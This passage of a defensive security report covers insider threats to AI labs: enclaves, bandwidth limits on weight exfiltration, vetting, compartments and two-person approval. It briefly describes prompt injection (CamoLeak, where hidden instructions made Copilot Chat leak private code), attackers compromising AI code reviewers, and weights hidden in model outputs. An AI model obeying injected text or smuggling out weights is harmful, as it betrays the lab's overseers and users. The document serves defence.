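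At the rack, a lab can keep the drives encrypted, disable spare sockets, and issue the rack key only for a named job. Searches at the exit give it another chance to catch a theft, and a guard who finds a drive in Ines's bag can stop her immediately. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, points out that weight files run to terabytes and so can't be memorised. Ines has to carry them out or transmit them. A memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte, so the search would have to be thorough, and it wouldn't prevent sabotage.

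### Administrators who never come through a door

Many of the people with the most control over a server work on it remotely. Each server usually has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on its main circuit board. It lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change how it starts up and replace its firmware, the basic software beneath the operating system. The controller works even if the operating system does not, and security software running on the server may not detect actions taken through it. IAPS lists the management networks that connect these controllers as one route an attacker could use to steal model weights.

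The four layers in the example do not restrict an administrator who works from home, however secure the vestibule is. They also do not restrict an AI agent that a lab has given an administrator's permissions.

NIST's most recent work concentrates on this side of the problem. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST released for comment in July 2026, also divide a data centre into zones, but they mean groups of functions rather than rooms:

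- The computing zone trains and runs the models.
- The data storage zone holds the training data and the models.
- The access zone connects users, administrators and outside networks to the rest.
- The management zone configures and monitors the machines, and includes the route to the baseboard controllers.

One hall may contain parts of all four zones, so a list of doors is little help in working out who can cross from one zone to another. Guo and Tomlinson list insiders among the main threats, and warn that the controllers can leak credentials or give an attacker a way into the server itself. They leave out the site perimeter, the building and the personnel, which NIST is covering in separate work. The two drafts are therefore hard to rank against each other. Thiergart and colleagues set requirements, including some for rooms, guards and clearances that NIST's draft does not cover, while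 Guo and Tomlinson mainly analyse threats and suggest remedies as groundwork for later guidelines.

The SL5 draft rules out remote administration. The protected network has no outside connection, and every machine on it must be in a Red Zone, so an administrator has to pass through a vestibule before logging in. The physical controls therefore apply to network access as well. This is probably too burdensome for a lab that isn't aiming at SL5, because nobody who maintains the machines could do so from home. Such a lab has to rely on limiting what each account can do.

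### Cleaners and repair technicians

A cleaner has no account on any server, but often has a badge that opens many rooms at hours when nobody else is there. Duggan and Scharmer tell analysts to assume that everyone with access knows enough to carry out the task. For example, analysts cannot assume that the janitor does not know how to operate the reactor. A cleaner also needs very little knowledge to plug in a device that somebody else has prepared.

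The lab can solve most of this by not letting cleaners into the cage alone. The 20 people on the cage's access list can sweep the floor themselves, or the cleaner can come while two of them are working there. Neither arrangement works for a technician, whose job is to open the machine.

Technicians may also come often. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly. Suppose outside technicians make ten half-hour repairs a day in one hall. If two cleared people have to be present for each repair, this takes ten hours of cleared staff time a day. A lab with that workload will be tempted to let one escort watch three technicians, or to give a technician the staff know well their own badge.

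The escort must also understand the work. If Tomas replaces a pump while someone from the front desk watches, the escort can confirm that he stayed in the room, but probably could not tell a pressure sensor from a recording device. An engineer who knows the cooling system could. For faulty servers, it may be cheaper for cleared staff to remove the broken part and pass it to a technician in a Black Zone. The lab should instead destroy broken drives on site, even if this voids the warranty, because they may still hold readable data.

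### Rented data centres

A lab that rents space may control only its own cage and racks. The landlord usually runs the gate, the building entrance and the hall, employs the guards, and keeps the badge records. The landlord's technicians are insiders too, but the lab did not hire them and cannot dismiss them. Other tenants' engineers may walk past the cage every day.

In the worked example, a lab that loses control of the outer layers still has a 0.8 chance of detecting an outsider at the cage, but the detection is timely only if the landlord's guards arrive in under 300 seconds. The contract should state a response time, and the lab should test it with an unannounced alarm. The lab also needs to know who can add a name to the hall's list and whether the landlord keeps a spare key to the cage.

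Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the building's operator must guard against malicious code from both. One technical answer is confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the operator cannot read. If it worked perfectly, a lab would have much less reason to care who held the keys to the server room.

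Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for current commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, so the manufacturer does not undertake to stop a landlord's technician who can open the server and tamper with the chip. They also leave open whether the machines that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building. If they need their own building, a lab aiming for SL5 could not keep its weights in a shared hall.

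## Staged permissions on computers and code

Most of a lab's researchers have no reason to enter the server hall. They use its machines over a network, and the lab can put a series of checks on that route too. These checks can be more specific than those on a door, so the lab can, for example, let someone run a model for one afternoon without letting them copy it.

### One request, step by step

Marek, a hypothetical researcher, wants to know why a new model flatters its users. He plans to ask it 10,000 questions and record its internal activity as it answers. The lab restricts access to this model's weights, so he has to request it.

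1. The access system looks up Marek's role. Researchers who study the insides of models may request this kind of access, and recruiters may not.
2. Marek gives a reason. He names the project, the model and the measurements he wants, and the person responsible for the weights compares this with the project's plan. A strict lab would also require a colleague's approval.
3. The permission gets a time limit, from Monday at 9 a.m. to Friday at 6 p.m.
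4. On Monday the system checks Marek's laptop, which must belong to the lab and have an encrypted disk and current software.
5. Marek's program runs on a separate network that holds the weights. He sends the program in and gets a file of measurements back.
6. At 6 p.m. on Friday the permission expires.

The lab has to decide what happens when a permission expires. If the system only refuses new logins after 6 p.m., a session that Marek opened at 5.55 may stay open all weekend. If the system stops everything he is running, it may destroy a four-day job that needed ten more minutes. A sensible compromise is to let the job finish but prevent Marek from changing it or starting another.

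An impersonator with Marek's password would struggle with this process, because they would also need his laptop and a believable project. Marek has both, so if he is malicious he can request access for a real project and misuse it. The lab therefore depends on the separate network to limit what he can take.

### Roles, need-to-know and time limits

Role-based access attaches permissions to a job rather than a person. Someone who joins a team gets its permissions and loses them on moving elsewhere. This is easy to run but coarse, since all members get the same access whatever they are working on. Need-to-know access is based on the work instead, so two people with the same role can open different files. Time-limited access also restricts permissions to the period when people need the files.

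Marek can fail any one of these tests while passing the others. His role doesn't give him access to the payroll records. It would allow him to read another team's training recipe, but his project doesn't use that recipe, so he fails the need-to-know test. In June he cannot open the weights he studied in March, although his role is the same and he had a good reason to use them then.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place role-based access and informal need-to-know at level 2 of their scale for protecting research methods, and they consider many of the measures at that level cheap for their benefit. Level 3, which is meant to stop insiders, adds time limits on powerful permissions.

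Time limits reduce the hours in which an impersonator can use someone's access. If 20 people have standing access to a set of weights, their accounts are open for a combined 3,360 hours a week. If each person instead requests five hours a week, the total falls to 100 hours. An impersonator who takes over one of these accounts at a random moment would find it open about 3% of the time. The improvement is smaller against an impersonator who can wait for the next session.

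### Using, reading, changing and granting

"Access to the model" can mean any of four permissions. The most limited is permission to use the model by sending prompts and getting answers, with the lab's filters and logs in place.

Permission to read the weights is much more serious, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it and then run the model without the filters. Even using a model reveals a little about its weights, since every answer depends on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of some OpenAI models, the table that converts tokens into numbers. Experts disagree about how much more such attacks could recover.

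Someone who can change the weights can damage the model or give it a hidden behaviour without taking anything out of the building. A lab can grant permission to change weights separately from other permissions. Marek needs to read the weights for his measurements but not change them, while an automated training program has to write new weights all day.

The most dangerous permission is the power to change who has permission, because its holder can obtain all the others. Suppose Ines, the engineer from earlier sections, can edit the access list but cannot open the weights. At 2 p.m. she adds herself to the list of readers and opens them, and at 2.10 she removes her name. A manager who reviews the list that evening sees nothing wrong. Only a record of changes to the list would show what happened, and it must be one Ines cannot edit. She could also remove everyone else and lock the lab out of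 its own model. If nobody oversees the administrators, the checks on researchers like Marek leave the lab unprotected against the people with the most power.

Permission to change code can also give someone access to the weights. Ines maintains the software that loads the weights, which has to read them to do so. If she can release a new version without review, she can make it copy the weights somewhere else, even though her own account cannot open the file. A lab that lists who can read its weights should therefore include everyone who can change a program that reads them.

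### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft standard isolates the model weights from most of the lab's own network. It places them in weight enclaves, subnetworks that also contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals. Other machines can reach an enclave only through controlled connections.

Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run in an enclave, so Ines could not slip in an unreviewed version of her software. If she changed one character after the review, the signature would no longer match. The draft also bans interactive coding there, where commands run as soon as someone types them, because a person could copy a file with a single line that no colleague has read.

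These rules would slow Marek down. Studying a model's insides takes a lot of trial and error, and he might normally try 20 variations in an afternoon. If each one has to wait a day for testing and signing, the same work takes four working weeks, unless he can plan the variations in advance and submit them together.

The draft allows faster work elsewhere on the protected network. Researchers can run unreviewed code there in confined environments with limited privileges, and lower-risk models can stay outside the enclaves. Marek could debug his program on one of those models first. The draft predicts that AI systems will work the same way, with a protected model writing experiments that then run outside the enclave.

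Review can also miss a hidden flaw in a program, or several individually harmless operations that leak data when run in a particular order. The draft proposes that the AI chips themselves check signatures, and suggests that they could also enforce an approved order of operations. It does not settle whether this is feasible for training or for research like Marek's.

An enclave protects the weights only if no copies exist elsewhere. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says that current best practice at leading labs does not reach SL5.

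### How long a theft would take

The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave and calls for hardware to enforce the limit. Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a slow connection can be a real obstacle to a thief.

A weight file of 2 terabytes, an illustrative size, contains 16 trillion bits. A fast data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second, so the file could leave in 160 seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take about 23 days. The last column of the table is based on RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file.

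| Outbound limit | Whole file (2 terabytes) | A tenth of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can compress weights far more than labs normally do, so a generous margin is wise.

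Like the cage in the server hall, delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Suppose the lab has a 5% chance of noticing the leak on any given day. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief has about a 31% chance of getting the whole file out undetected, and an 89% chance of getting a tenth of it out. At 10 kilobytes per second, the chance of getting a tenth out undetected falls below 1 in 100,000. The goal in the draft is a transfer limit that makes theft infeasible even if nobody notices, but the draft does not yet give a figure.

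The limit is hard to set because legitimate work uses the same connection. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces roughly 400 bytes per second, so a limit of 10 kilobytes per second allows about 25 answers at a time. That might be enough for a small research group, but not for a lab with hundreds of researchers or thousands of AI agents. The draft suggests sending out less data, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or by releasing only totals. Labs could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, though that gives more systems direct access to the weights.

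Bandwidth limits work poorly for small models. At 1 megabyte per second, someone could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in under six hours. The draft therefore calls for other controls wherever a model is not much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

A limit on data volume also doesn't check what the data contains, so a thief could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs to make this harder, with the aim of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

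At least one lab already limits outbound data. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" bandwidth controls around the company's model weights, among more than 100 security measures.

Anything too large for the connection has to travel on an encrypted drive. Under the draft, each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave, so someone has to carry a 2-terabyte model between sites. That gives an insider physical possession of the weights, although the encryption helps if they don't have the key. These restrictions also make it difficult to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft leaves unsolved.

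### Who may handle the weights

Some staff still have to work with the weights directly. The SL5 draft assigns every position in a lab one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. SenL-1 is ordinary company access. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, whose access is divided into compartments. Access increases with each level in between, and a companion document sets the exact limits of those levels.

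| Level | Checks | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Report travel; acknowledge the two-person authorization rule |
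| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of how the person uses restricted systems | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, with the other levels in between. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a higher level or whose behaviour raises concern. The schedule alone is a weak defence. If someone starts threatening a custodian at a random point in the cycle, the next scheduled screening is on average six and a half months away at SenL-5 and nine months away at SenL-1. The lab therefore has to rely mainly on monitoring between screenings, and the draft does not settle how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

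The draft also calls private vetting "inherently limited". Its disclosure form copies the US government's form for security clearances, but a lab can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully consult. The draft says that labs may need help from the government, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise includes personnel security in a proposed national programme.

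Government vetting would help, but a candidate prepared by a foreign agency might still pass it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call even cleared staff an imperfect defence against planted employees. They rely more on compartments, which limit such an employee to one part of the lab's secrets.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to protect research methods. A 500-word description of a new training technique takes up about 3 kilobytes, so an insider could send it out in under half a second even under the strictest limit in the table.

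In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists on this problem in a workshop and by correspondence. Participants said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Knowing what does not work is also valuable because it saves a rival from trying it, and this knowledge can be passed on in a few words.

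The study lists 44 ways to steal a lab's methods. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, bugging a meeting room, and steering a friendly conversation towards technical details. Conferences suit the last of these because researchers go there to talk about their work and may not know which details are secret. As a more exotic example, the study cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of crisps, vibrating as people talked.

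Participants consistently treated these human approaches as the most serious threat and rated them highly feasible for attackers of every strength. Some of the other easy routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, also depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The study's main remedy is to reduce how many people know each idea and how many devices store it. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At level 3, the lab sets up formal compartments with code names and access lists, monitors what passes between them, restricts screen captures, and bans personal devices for AI research. At level 4, it encrypts each compartment separately. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments or work on protected methods from home, and the lab restricts travel and may house staff on site.

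The higher levels are a lot to ask of people who could work elsewhere. The specialists mostly agreed on the first two levels and argued about the drawbacks of the rest. Neither side denied the security need or the harm strict measures would do to productivity. They disagreed about whether protecting a lab's ideas justified that harm.

### A researcher who needs to read widely

Marek's measurements suggest that the model's flattery began during training, but he can't tell whether it came from the data, the people who rated the model's answers, or a change in the training code. Four teams hold the relevant notes. A need-to-know rule works badly here because he would have to say which documents matter before reading them, and if the lab refuses him access, it may never find the fault.

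Least privilege allows whatever access a task needs. This task needs broad reading, so the principle does not require the lab to refuse access. The lab can still prohibit copying the weights, changing the code and editing the access list, because the task needs none of these. It could also let Marek search titles and short summaries from all four teams, then request the full documents that look useful. That would keep most of the detailed recipes closed, though a well-written summary can reveal an idea.

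Compartments still reduce the risk of leaks when a few researchers have access to all of them. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and 12 compartments. If everyone can read everything, there are 3,600 combinations of a person and a compartment, each a possible leak. If 295 researchers get two compartments each and five get all 12, the number falls to 650. But any one of those five could leak everything, so they need closer vetting, and their broad access should end with the project.

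Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say the level 5 ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. Most labs would probably do better to let a small group of people read across compartments than to impose a ban. A lab that expects a hostile state to recruit or plant someone in that group might reasonably choose the ban.

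### An AI agent that searches everything its user may see

Marek also has an AI agent that answers his questions by searching every document he has permission to read. Excess permissions do little harm while nobody has time to use them, but the agent makes them much more dangerous, even though it appears to add no new access. Suppose 40,000 documents are open to him, many because of old projects and careless default settings. At 20 documents a day, he would need about eight years of working days to read them all. An agent that reads one per second needs about 11 hours.

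If Marek is malicious, he can ask the agent for everything it can find about another team's training method, but even if he is honest, he may receive the same information by accident when he asks why an experiment failed. Someone who takes over his account no longer has to know where information is stored, because the agent can find it.

An attacker may not need the account, because some agents will follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document they read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used this weakness to extract source code and password-like secrets from private projects through GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant.

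Some assistants have wider access than any of their users. A coding assistant that can search a lab's whole codebase may suggest lines from a project that the user is not allowed to open. Checking the user's permissions at each search would prevent that. It would not help if the lab had trained the assistant on the restricted code, because the assistant can reproduce the code without searching for it. The lab has to keep such code out of the training data or limit the assistant to people who may see all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for control over this kind of training data at level 2, and at level 4 they rule out coding assistants that run outside the lab's systems.

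The lab can apply least privilege separately to an agent like Marek's by giving it its own account, with access only to the files for the current task and only while the task lasts. To explain a failed experiment, the agent might start with the experiment's logs and the team's notes. If it needs another team's recipe, it has to ask, and if the recipe is sensitive, someone other than Marek should decide. These limits mean the agent will sometimes miss a useful document.

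Giving the agent a separate account also makes the logs more useful. If the agent works under Marek's name, the logs show him opening thousands of files overnight. Security staff soon learn to ignore this activity, and would then be likely to ignore a real theft from the same account.

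## Approval by a second person

Limits on accounts cannot remove every dangerous permission, because somebody has to be able to copy the weights when a lab moves to a new data centre, and somebody has to edit the access lists. Two-person authorization stops these people from acting alone by requiring two authorized people to approve the action. Usually one person proposes it and a colleague agrees.

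### Two keys, or a maker and a checker

The best-known example is the launch procedure for US Minuteman nuclear missiles. When a launch order arrives, the crew's two officers compare the code in the order with a code in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. If the codes match, each officer puts a launch key into a slot and they turn the keys at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also check the code and turn its keys before the missiles launch.

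An officer who wanted to launch alone could not open the safe, so the system does not rely on the officers' good behaviour. But a second approval covers only the question the second person has to answer. The crew checks only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise, and the US president can give it without anyone else's agreement.

Banks apply the same idea to payments and call it maker and checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer, and another, the checker, confirms it before the money moves. Unlike missile officers, who do the same job at the same time, the maker and checker do different jobs and may do them an hour apart in different buildings. The bank's version suits most of an AI lab's work because the people who approve a command seldom sit next to the person who wrote it.

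Three other rules involve a second person, and labs can easily mistake them for two-person authorization. The table applies each one to Ines, the hypothetical engineer who maintains the software that loads the weights.

| Rule | What it requires | What Ines could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorization | A colleague approves the copying of weights before it starts | Anything the lab has not put on the list of actions that need approval |
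| Two-person presence | A colleague stays in the server room with her | Type a harmful command that the colleague does not read |
| Separation of duties | Ines writes the software and someone else releases it | Hide a flaw in the part she writes |
| Later review | Someone reads the log the next day | Finish the copy before anyone looks |

In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane. Many airlines and aviation authorities then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter when one pilot left. The attendant did not have to approve the remaining pilot's actions and probably could not have judged the pilot's settings, but could have opened the door to the other pilot. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

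Separation of duties divides a process so that no single job includes all of it. It supports two-person authorization, since a payment has no real check if the person who makes it can also approve it. In a small lab, the same engineer may write code and approve other people's code, which is fine if the software prevents anyone from approving their own request.

Reviewing an action afterwards works if the lab can undo it. If Marek, the researcher from the previous section, gives a training run the wrong setting, a colleague can find the error the next day and restart the run. But if someone copies the weights out of the lab, a colleague who discovers it the next day cannot get them back.

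### What the standards and one lab have asked for

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes two-person authorization as AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization". It requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for the privileged commands and other actions that the organisation chooses. A lab could therefore technically comply by choosing one rarely used command. Anyone assessing a lab's claim to use the control needs to see the list of commands and actions it covers.

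NIST also warns that the two approvers may collude, so it suggests rotating the duty. It adds that an organisation should weigh the risk of waiting for a second person when protecting the public or the environment requires an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce both warnings in the SL5 draft standard. In a lab, the equivalent might be an engineer who sees weights leaving the network at 3 a.m. and cannot cut the connection because the only other approver is asleep. A lab can avoid this by letting one person shut down a system even when starting it requires two.

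Choosing approvers at random makes collusion harder than following a published rota. Suppose Ines is malicious and one of the ten approvers is her accomplice. If the lab publishes a weekly rota, she can wait for the accomplice's turn, which comes within ten weeks. If the system picks an approver at random after she submits her request, she has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague reads a request she wanted to hide. Random choice works only if she cannot withdraw the request and try again.

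In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that labs apply "two-party control" to every system they use to develop, train, host and deploy their most advanced models. Nobody would have lasting access to the most critical environments. Anyone who needed to get in would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company said that large technology firms already worked this way, that even young labs without big budgets could do so, and that it was adopting the practice itself.

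The proposal combines a second approval with an end to standing access, and the two measures reinforce each other. An impersonator who takes over Ines's account at night has no access to the weights and must persuade a real coworker to grant it. However, the coworker learns only Ines's business reason for wanting access. Once inside, she may be able to run commands that the coworker never saw. The proposal also doesn't specify who the coworker should be, so two close friends on the same team would satisfy it.

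Thiergart and colleagues want labs to focus on operations that involve protected models or their keys. They would require at least one weight custodian, a person with the top clearance, to take part in authorizing every operation on the weights. One reason they give is that private background checks are weak.

The draft wording leaves unclear whether the approver must be a custodian. A custodian could make a request and have a junior colleague approve it, so the person with the most access would be checked by the person least confident about refusing. Labs would do better to require approval from a custodian who is not the requester.

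Doing that around the clock takes at least five custodians, since a week has 168 hours and each custodian works 40. A lab needs more to cover holidays, illness and times when a custodian is making a request of their own. Each extra custodian is one more person who could misuse the weights. It can manage with fewer by doing planned work on the weights only in office hours.

### One request, from proposal to expiry

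Ines needs to copy a set of weights to a new data centre. Noor, a hypothetical custodian, is on duty as an approver.

1. Ines submits the exact command, with the name of the file, the destination and her reason. The system stores the request and computes a digest of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The system sends the request to Noor, whom Ines did not choose. Noor sees the command itself as well as Ines's description of it.
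3. Noor looks up the destination in the lab's own inventory and finds that the address belongs to the new data centre. She approves with her own security key, and the system attaches her approval to the digest.
4. The server that holds the weights checks that the command matches the digest and that two different authorized people have approved it. Then it runs the command.
5. The permission expires after one use, or at 5 p.m. if Ines has not used it by then.

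Without the digest, Ines could get approval for a harmless command and then edit it. If the command reads its destination from a settings file that she can change, the digest has to cover that file too, or she could change the destination after approval. Without the expiry, Noor's approval would turn into standing access.

In the fourth step, the machine that holds the asset checks for both approvals before it acts. Labs can leave out this step most easily, but without it two-person authorization does not limit a malicious insider. Many teams ask for approvals in a chat channel or on a ticket, and the engineer then runs the command from an account that could have run it anyway. This catches mistakes and leaves a record, but a malicious engineer can run the command without asking.

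If an administrator of the approval system can add a second account of their own to the list of approvers, they can supply both approvals. Changes to that list, and to the two-person rule itself, therefore also need approval from two people.

An AI agent that works for Ines should count as Ines, so she cannot approve its requests to copy weights. An AI reviewer should not count as the second person either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code containing patterns designed to compromise the AI systems that review it, and they treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. An AI reviewer can still help Noor by explaining what an unfamiliar command does or rejecting bad requests before she sees them, as long as its approval does not replace hers.

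### How much the second approval is worth

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the approver. It assumes that 1% of a lab's staff are malicious, that malicious requesters always ask for something harmful, that malicious approvers always agree, and that the system picks approvers at random.

If honest approvers read every request and refuse the harmful ones, a harmful request passes only when both people are malicious. The chance that both are malicious is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 0.01% of all requests are harmful and approved. In 100,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful and 10 of those get through.

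If honest approvers approve 30% of requests without reading them, a harmful request passes when the approver is malicious, or is honest but does not read it. The probability of this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.307. Harmful requests that pass then make up 0.01 × 0.307 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%, of all requests. The second approval still stops more than two-thirds of harmful requests, but it lets through about 31 times as many as it would if honest approvers read every request.

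| Arrangement | Harmful requests that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No second approval | 1,000 |
| One approver who reads everything | 10 |
| One approver who waves through 30% unread | 307 |
| Two such approvers, acting independently | 94 |
| Four such approvers, acting independently | 9 |

By this calculation, a lab needs four inattentive approvers to match one attentive one. Adding signatures is an inefficient way to make up for approvers who do not read what they sign, and it may work worse in practice than the table suggests, because each of the four may assume that the others have checked.

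The 30% is also an average. Every approver might skip three requests in ten, or three approvers in ten might never read any, which their colleagues would soon know. If Ines can choose an approver who never reads requests, all 1,000 harmful requests pass. This is a stronger reason than collusion for letting the system choose the approver.

### Checks that repeat the first person's mistake

Hospitals have far more experience with second checks than AI labs do. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records.

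The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one for more than nine in ten. Only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent, meaning the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing it from the first. In nearly all the others, the first nurse passed on information that could sway the second, for example by saying the dose aloud and asking whether it was right. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors among the doses that required a check.

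When checks were optional and nurses chose to do one, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. People may check better when they have decided that a check is worth doing, but the nurses also chose which doses to check, so those doses may have differed in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. In an earlier review, Alain Koyama and colleagues looked at 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces medication errors compared with a single check.

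These studies are about nurses' honest mistakes, but a malicious requester will word the summary to mislead the approver. If compulsory checks did so little against errors that nobody was hiding, a lab should not expect much from an approver who reads "routine copy to backup" and clicks yes. In the example, Noor's check was independent because she looked up the destination herself.

Independent approvers can also all rely on the same false information. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although moving money out of the wallet required several people's signatures. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that the signers used. The page showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves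 control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

A fourth or fifth signer using the same page would have seen the same routine transfer. The multiplication in the table above does not apply to an attack like this, because one deception fools everyone who uses the page. The rule worked as designed, since the required number of authorized people did approve. The failure was in the second step of Ines's example, where the approver sees exactly what will run.

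A lab can reduce this risk by having the approver read the request on a separate device, with software that a different team maintains. The software should get the command directly from the stored request, and the device has to show it in a form a person can understand. If Noor sees only a 64-character digest, she can confirm that two screens match, but not that the weights are going to the right place.

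### Accomplices and hostages

Real conspirators choose each other, but the calculation assumed that malicious people end up together only by chance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes security failures at nuclear sites, banks, military bases and other guarded places. It cites one database of insider crimes in which about 10% of cases involved several insiders working together.

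That figure can be put into the example, roughly. If 100 of the 1,000 malicious requesters have an accomplice and can choose that person as approver, those 100 requests pass. So do about 9 of the other 900, by chance. The total is 109 instead of 10, even though every honest approver reads everything. (The 10% describes crimes that someone recorded, which may differ from the share of malicious staff who could find a partner.)

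Insiders sometimes work together. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. In 1998, according to Russia's security service, a group of insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. Security specialists still tend to discount the threat of collusion. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group.

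Two honest people can also fail together if someone threatens them both. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

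The two-manager rule made the crime harder because the thieves had to find and control two households on the same night, but it also let them know exactly whom to kidnap. A lab makes such planning more difficult if it keeps the list of approvers private and chooses among them at the last moment. A one-day delay before any large copy of the weights would also help, because the thieves would have to hold the families for longer and colleagues would have more time to notice that two custodians were behaving oddly.

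Two-person authorization still helps against groups, because an attacker has to recruit or threaten two people instead of one, and each attempt at recruitment risks a report to the security team. A lab that expects a determined state to attack should assume that some pairs will fail, and should keep output limits and separate logs as backups.

### An approver who understands, and has time to read

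The US Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to know the task and to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. A lab can similarly ask whether an approver would recognise a bad request. Noor can probably judge a command that copies files, but she may be unable to judge a 400-line change to the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. If she can't, the lab needs an approver from the training team, perhaps in addition to her.

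The people who understand Ines's software best are her teammates, which limits how independent an approver can be. They like her, rely on her to approve their requests and may have the same blind spots. An engineer from another team has fewer reasons to be lenient but will miss more. A teammate is usually good enough for ordinary code changes. Someone from another team is the better choice for approving copies of weights, because copying is simple to describe and very harmful if abused.

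If a lab sends 240 requests a day to four approvers who each have an hour to review them, each request gets one minute. If only 20 of the requests involve weights, keys or access lists, and the lab requires approval only for those, each can get 12 minutes.

Sending approvers too many harmless requests uses up their time and also teaches them that the answer is always yes. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar problem with alarms at Y-12, a US site in Tennessee that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system there produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters went through four layers of fences and set off several detectors. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building and pouring blood on it. Guards inside heard the hammering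 before dawn but assumed it was construction work.

A lab can find out whether its approvers read the requests they approve by sending them fake harmful ones and counting how many they let through. The test has to be a surprise. At the same Tennessee site, the US Department of Energy's inspector general found in 2004 that the security contractor had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards had been scoring "outstanding", and the contractor had collected $2.2 million in bonuses for their performance. A manager whose own bonus depends on the approvers' score should not know when the fake requests are coming.

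### Freedom to refuse

A second person's approval is not a real check if that person cannot refuse. Outright threats are rare, but ordinary pressure is much more common. Ines may be senior to Noor, or a product launch may depend on the copy finishing. Bunn and Sagan found that staff bend security rules to meet deadlines and to stay on good terms with colleagues, and that managers sometimes tell them to. If the approvers share a boss, that boss can pressure them both.

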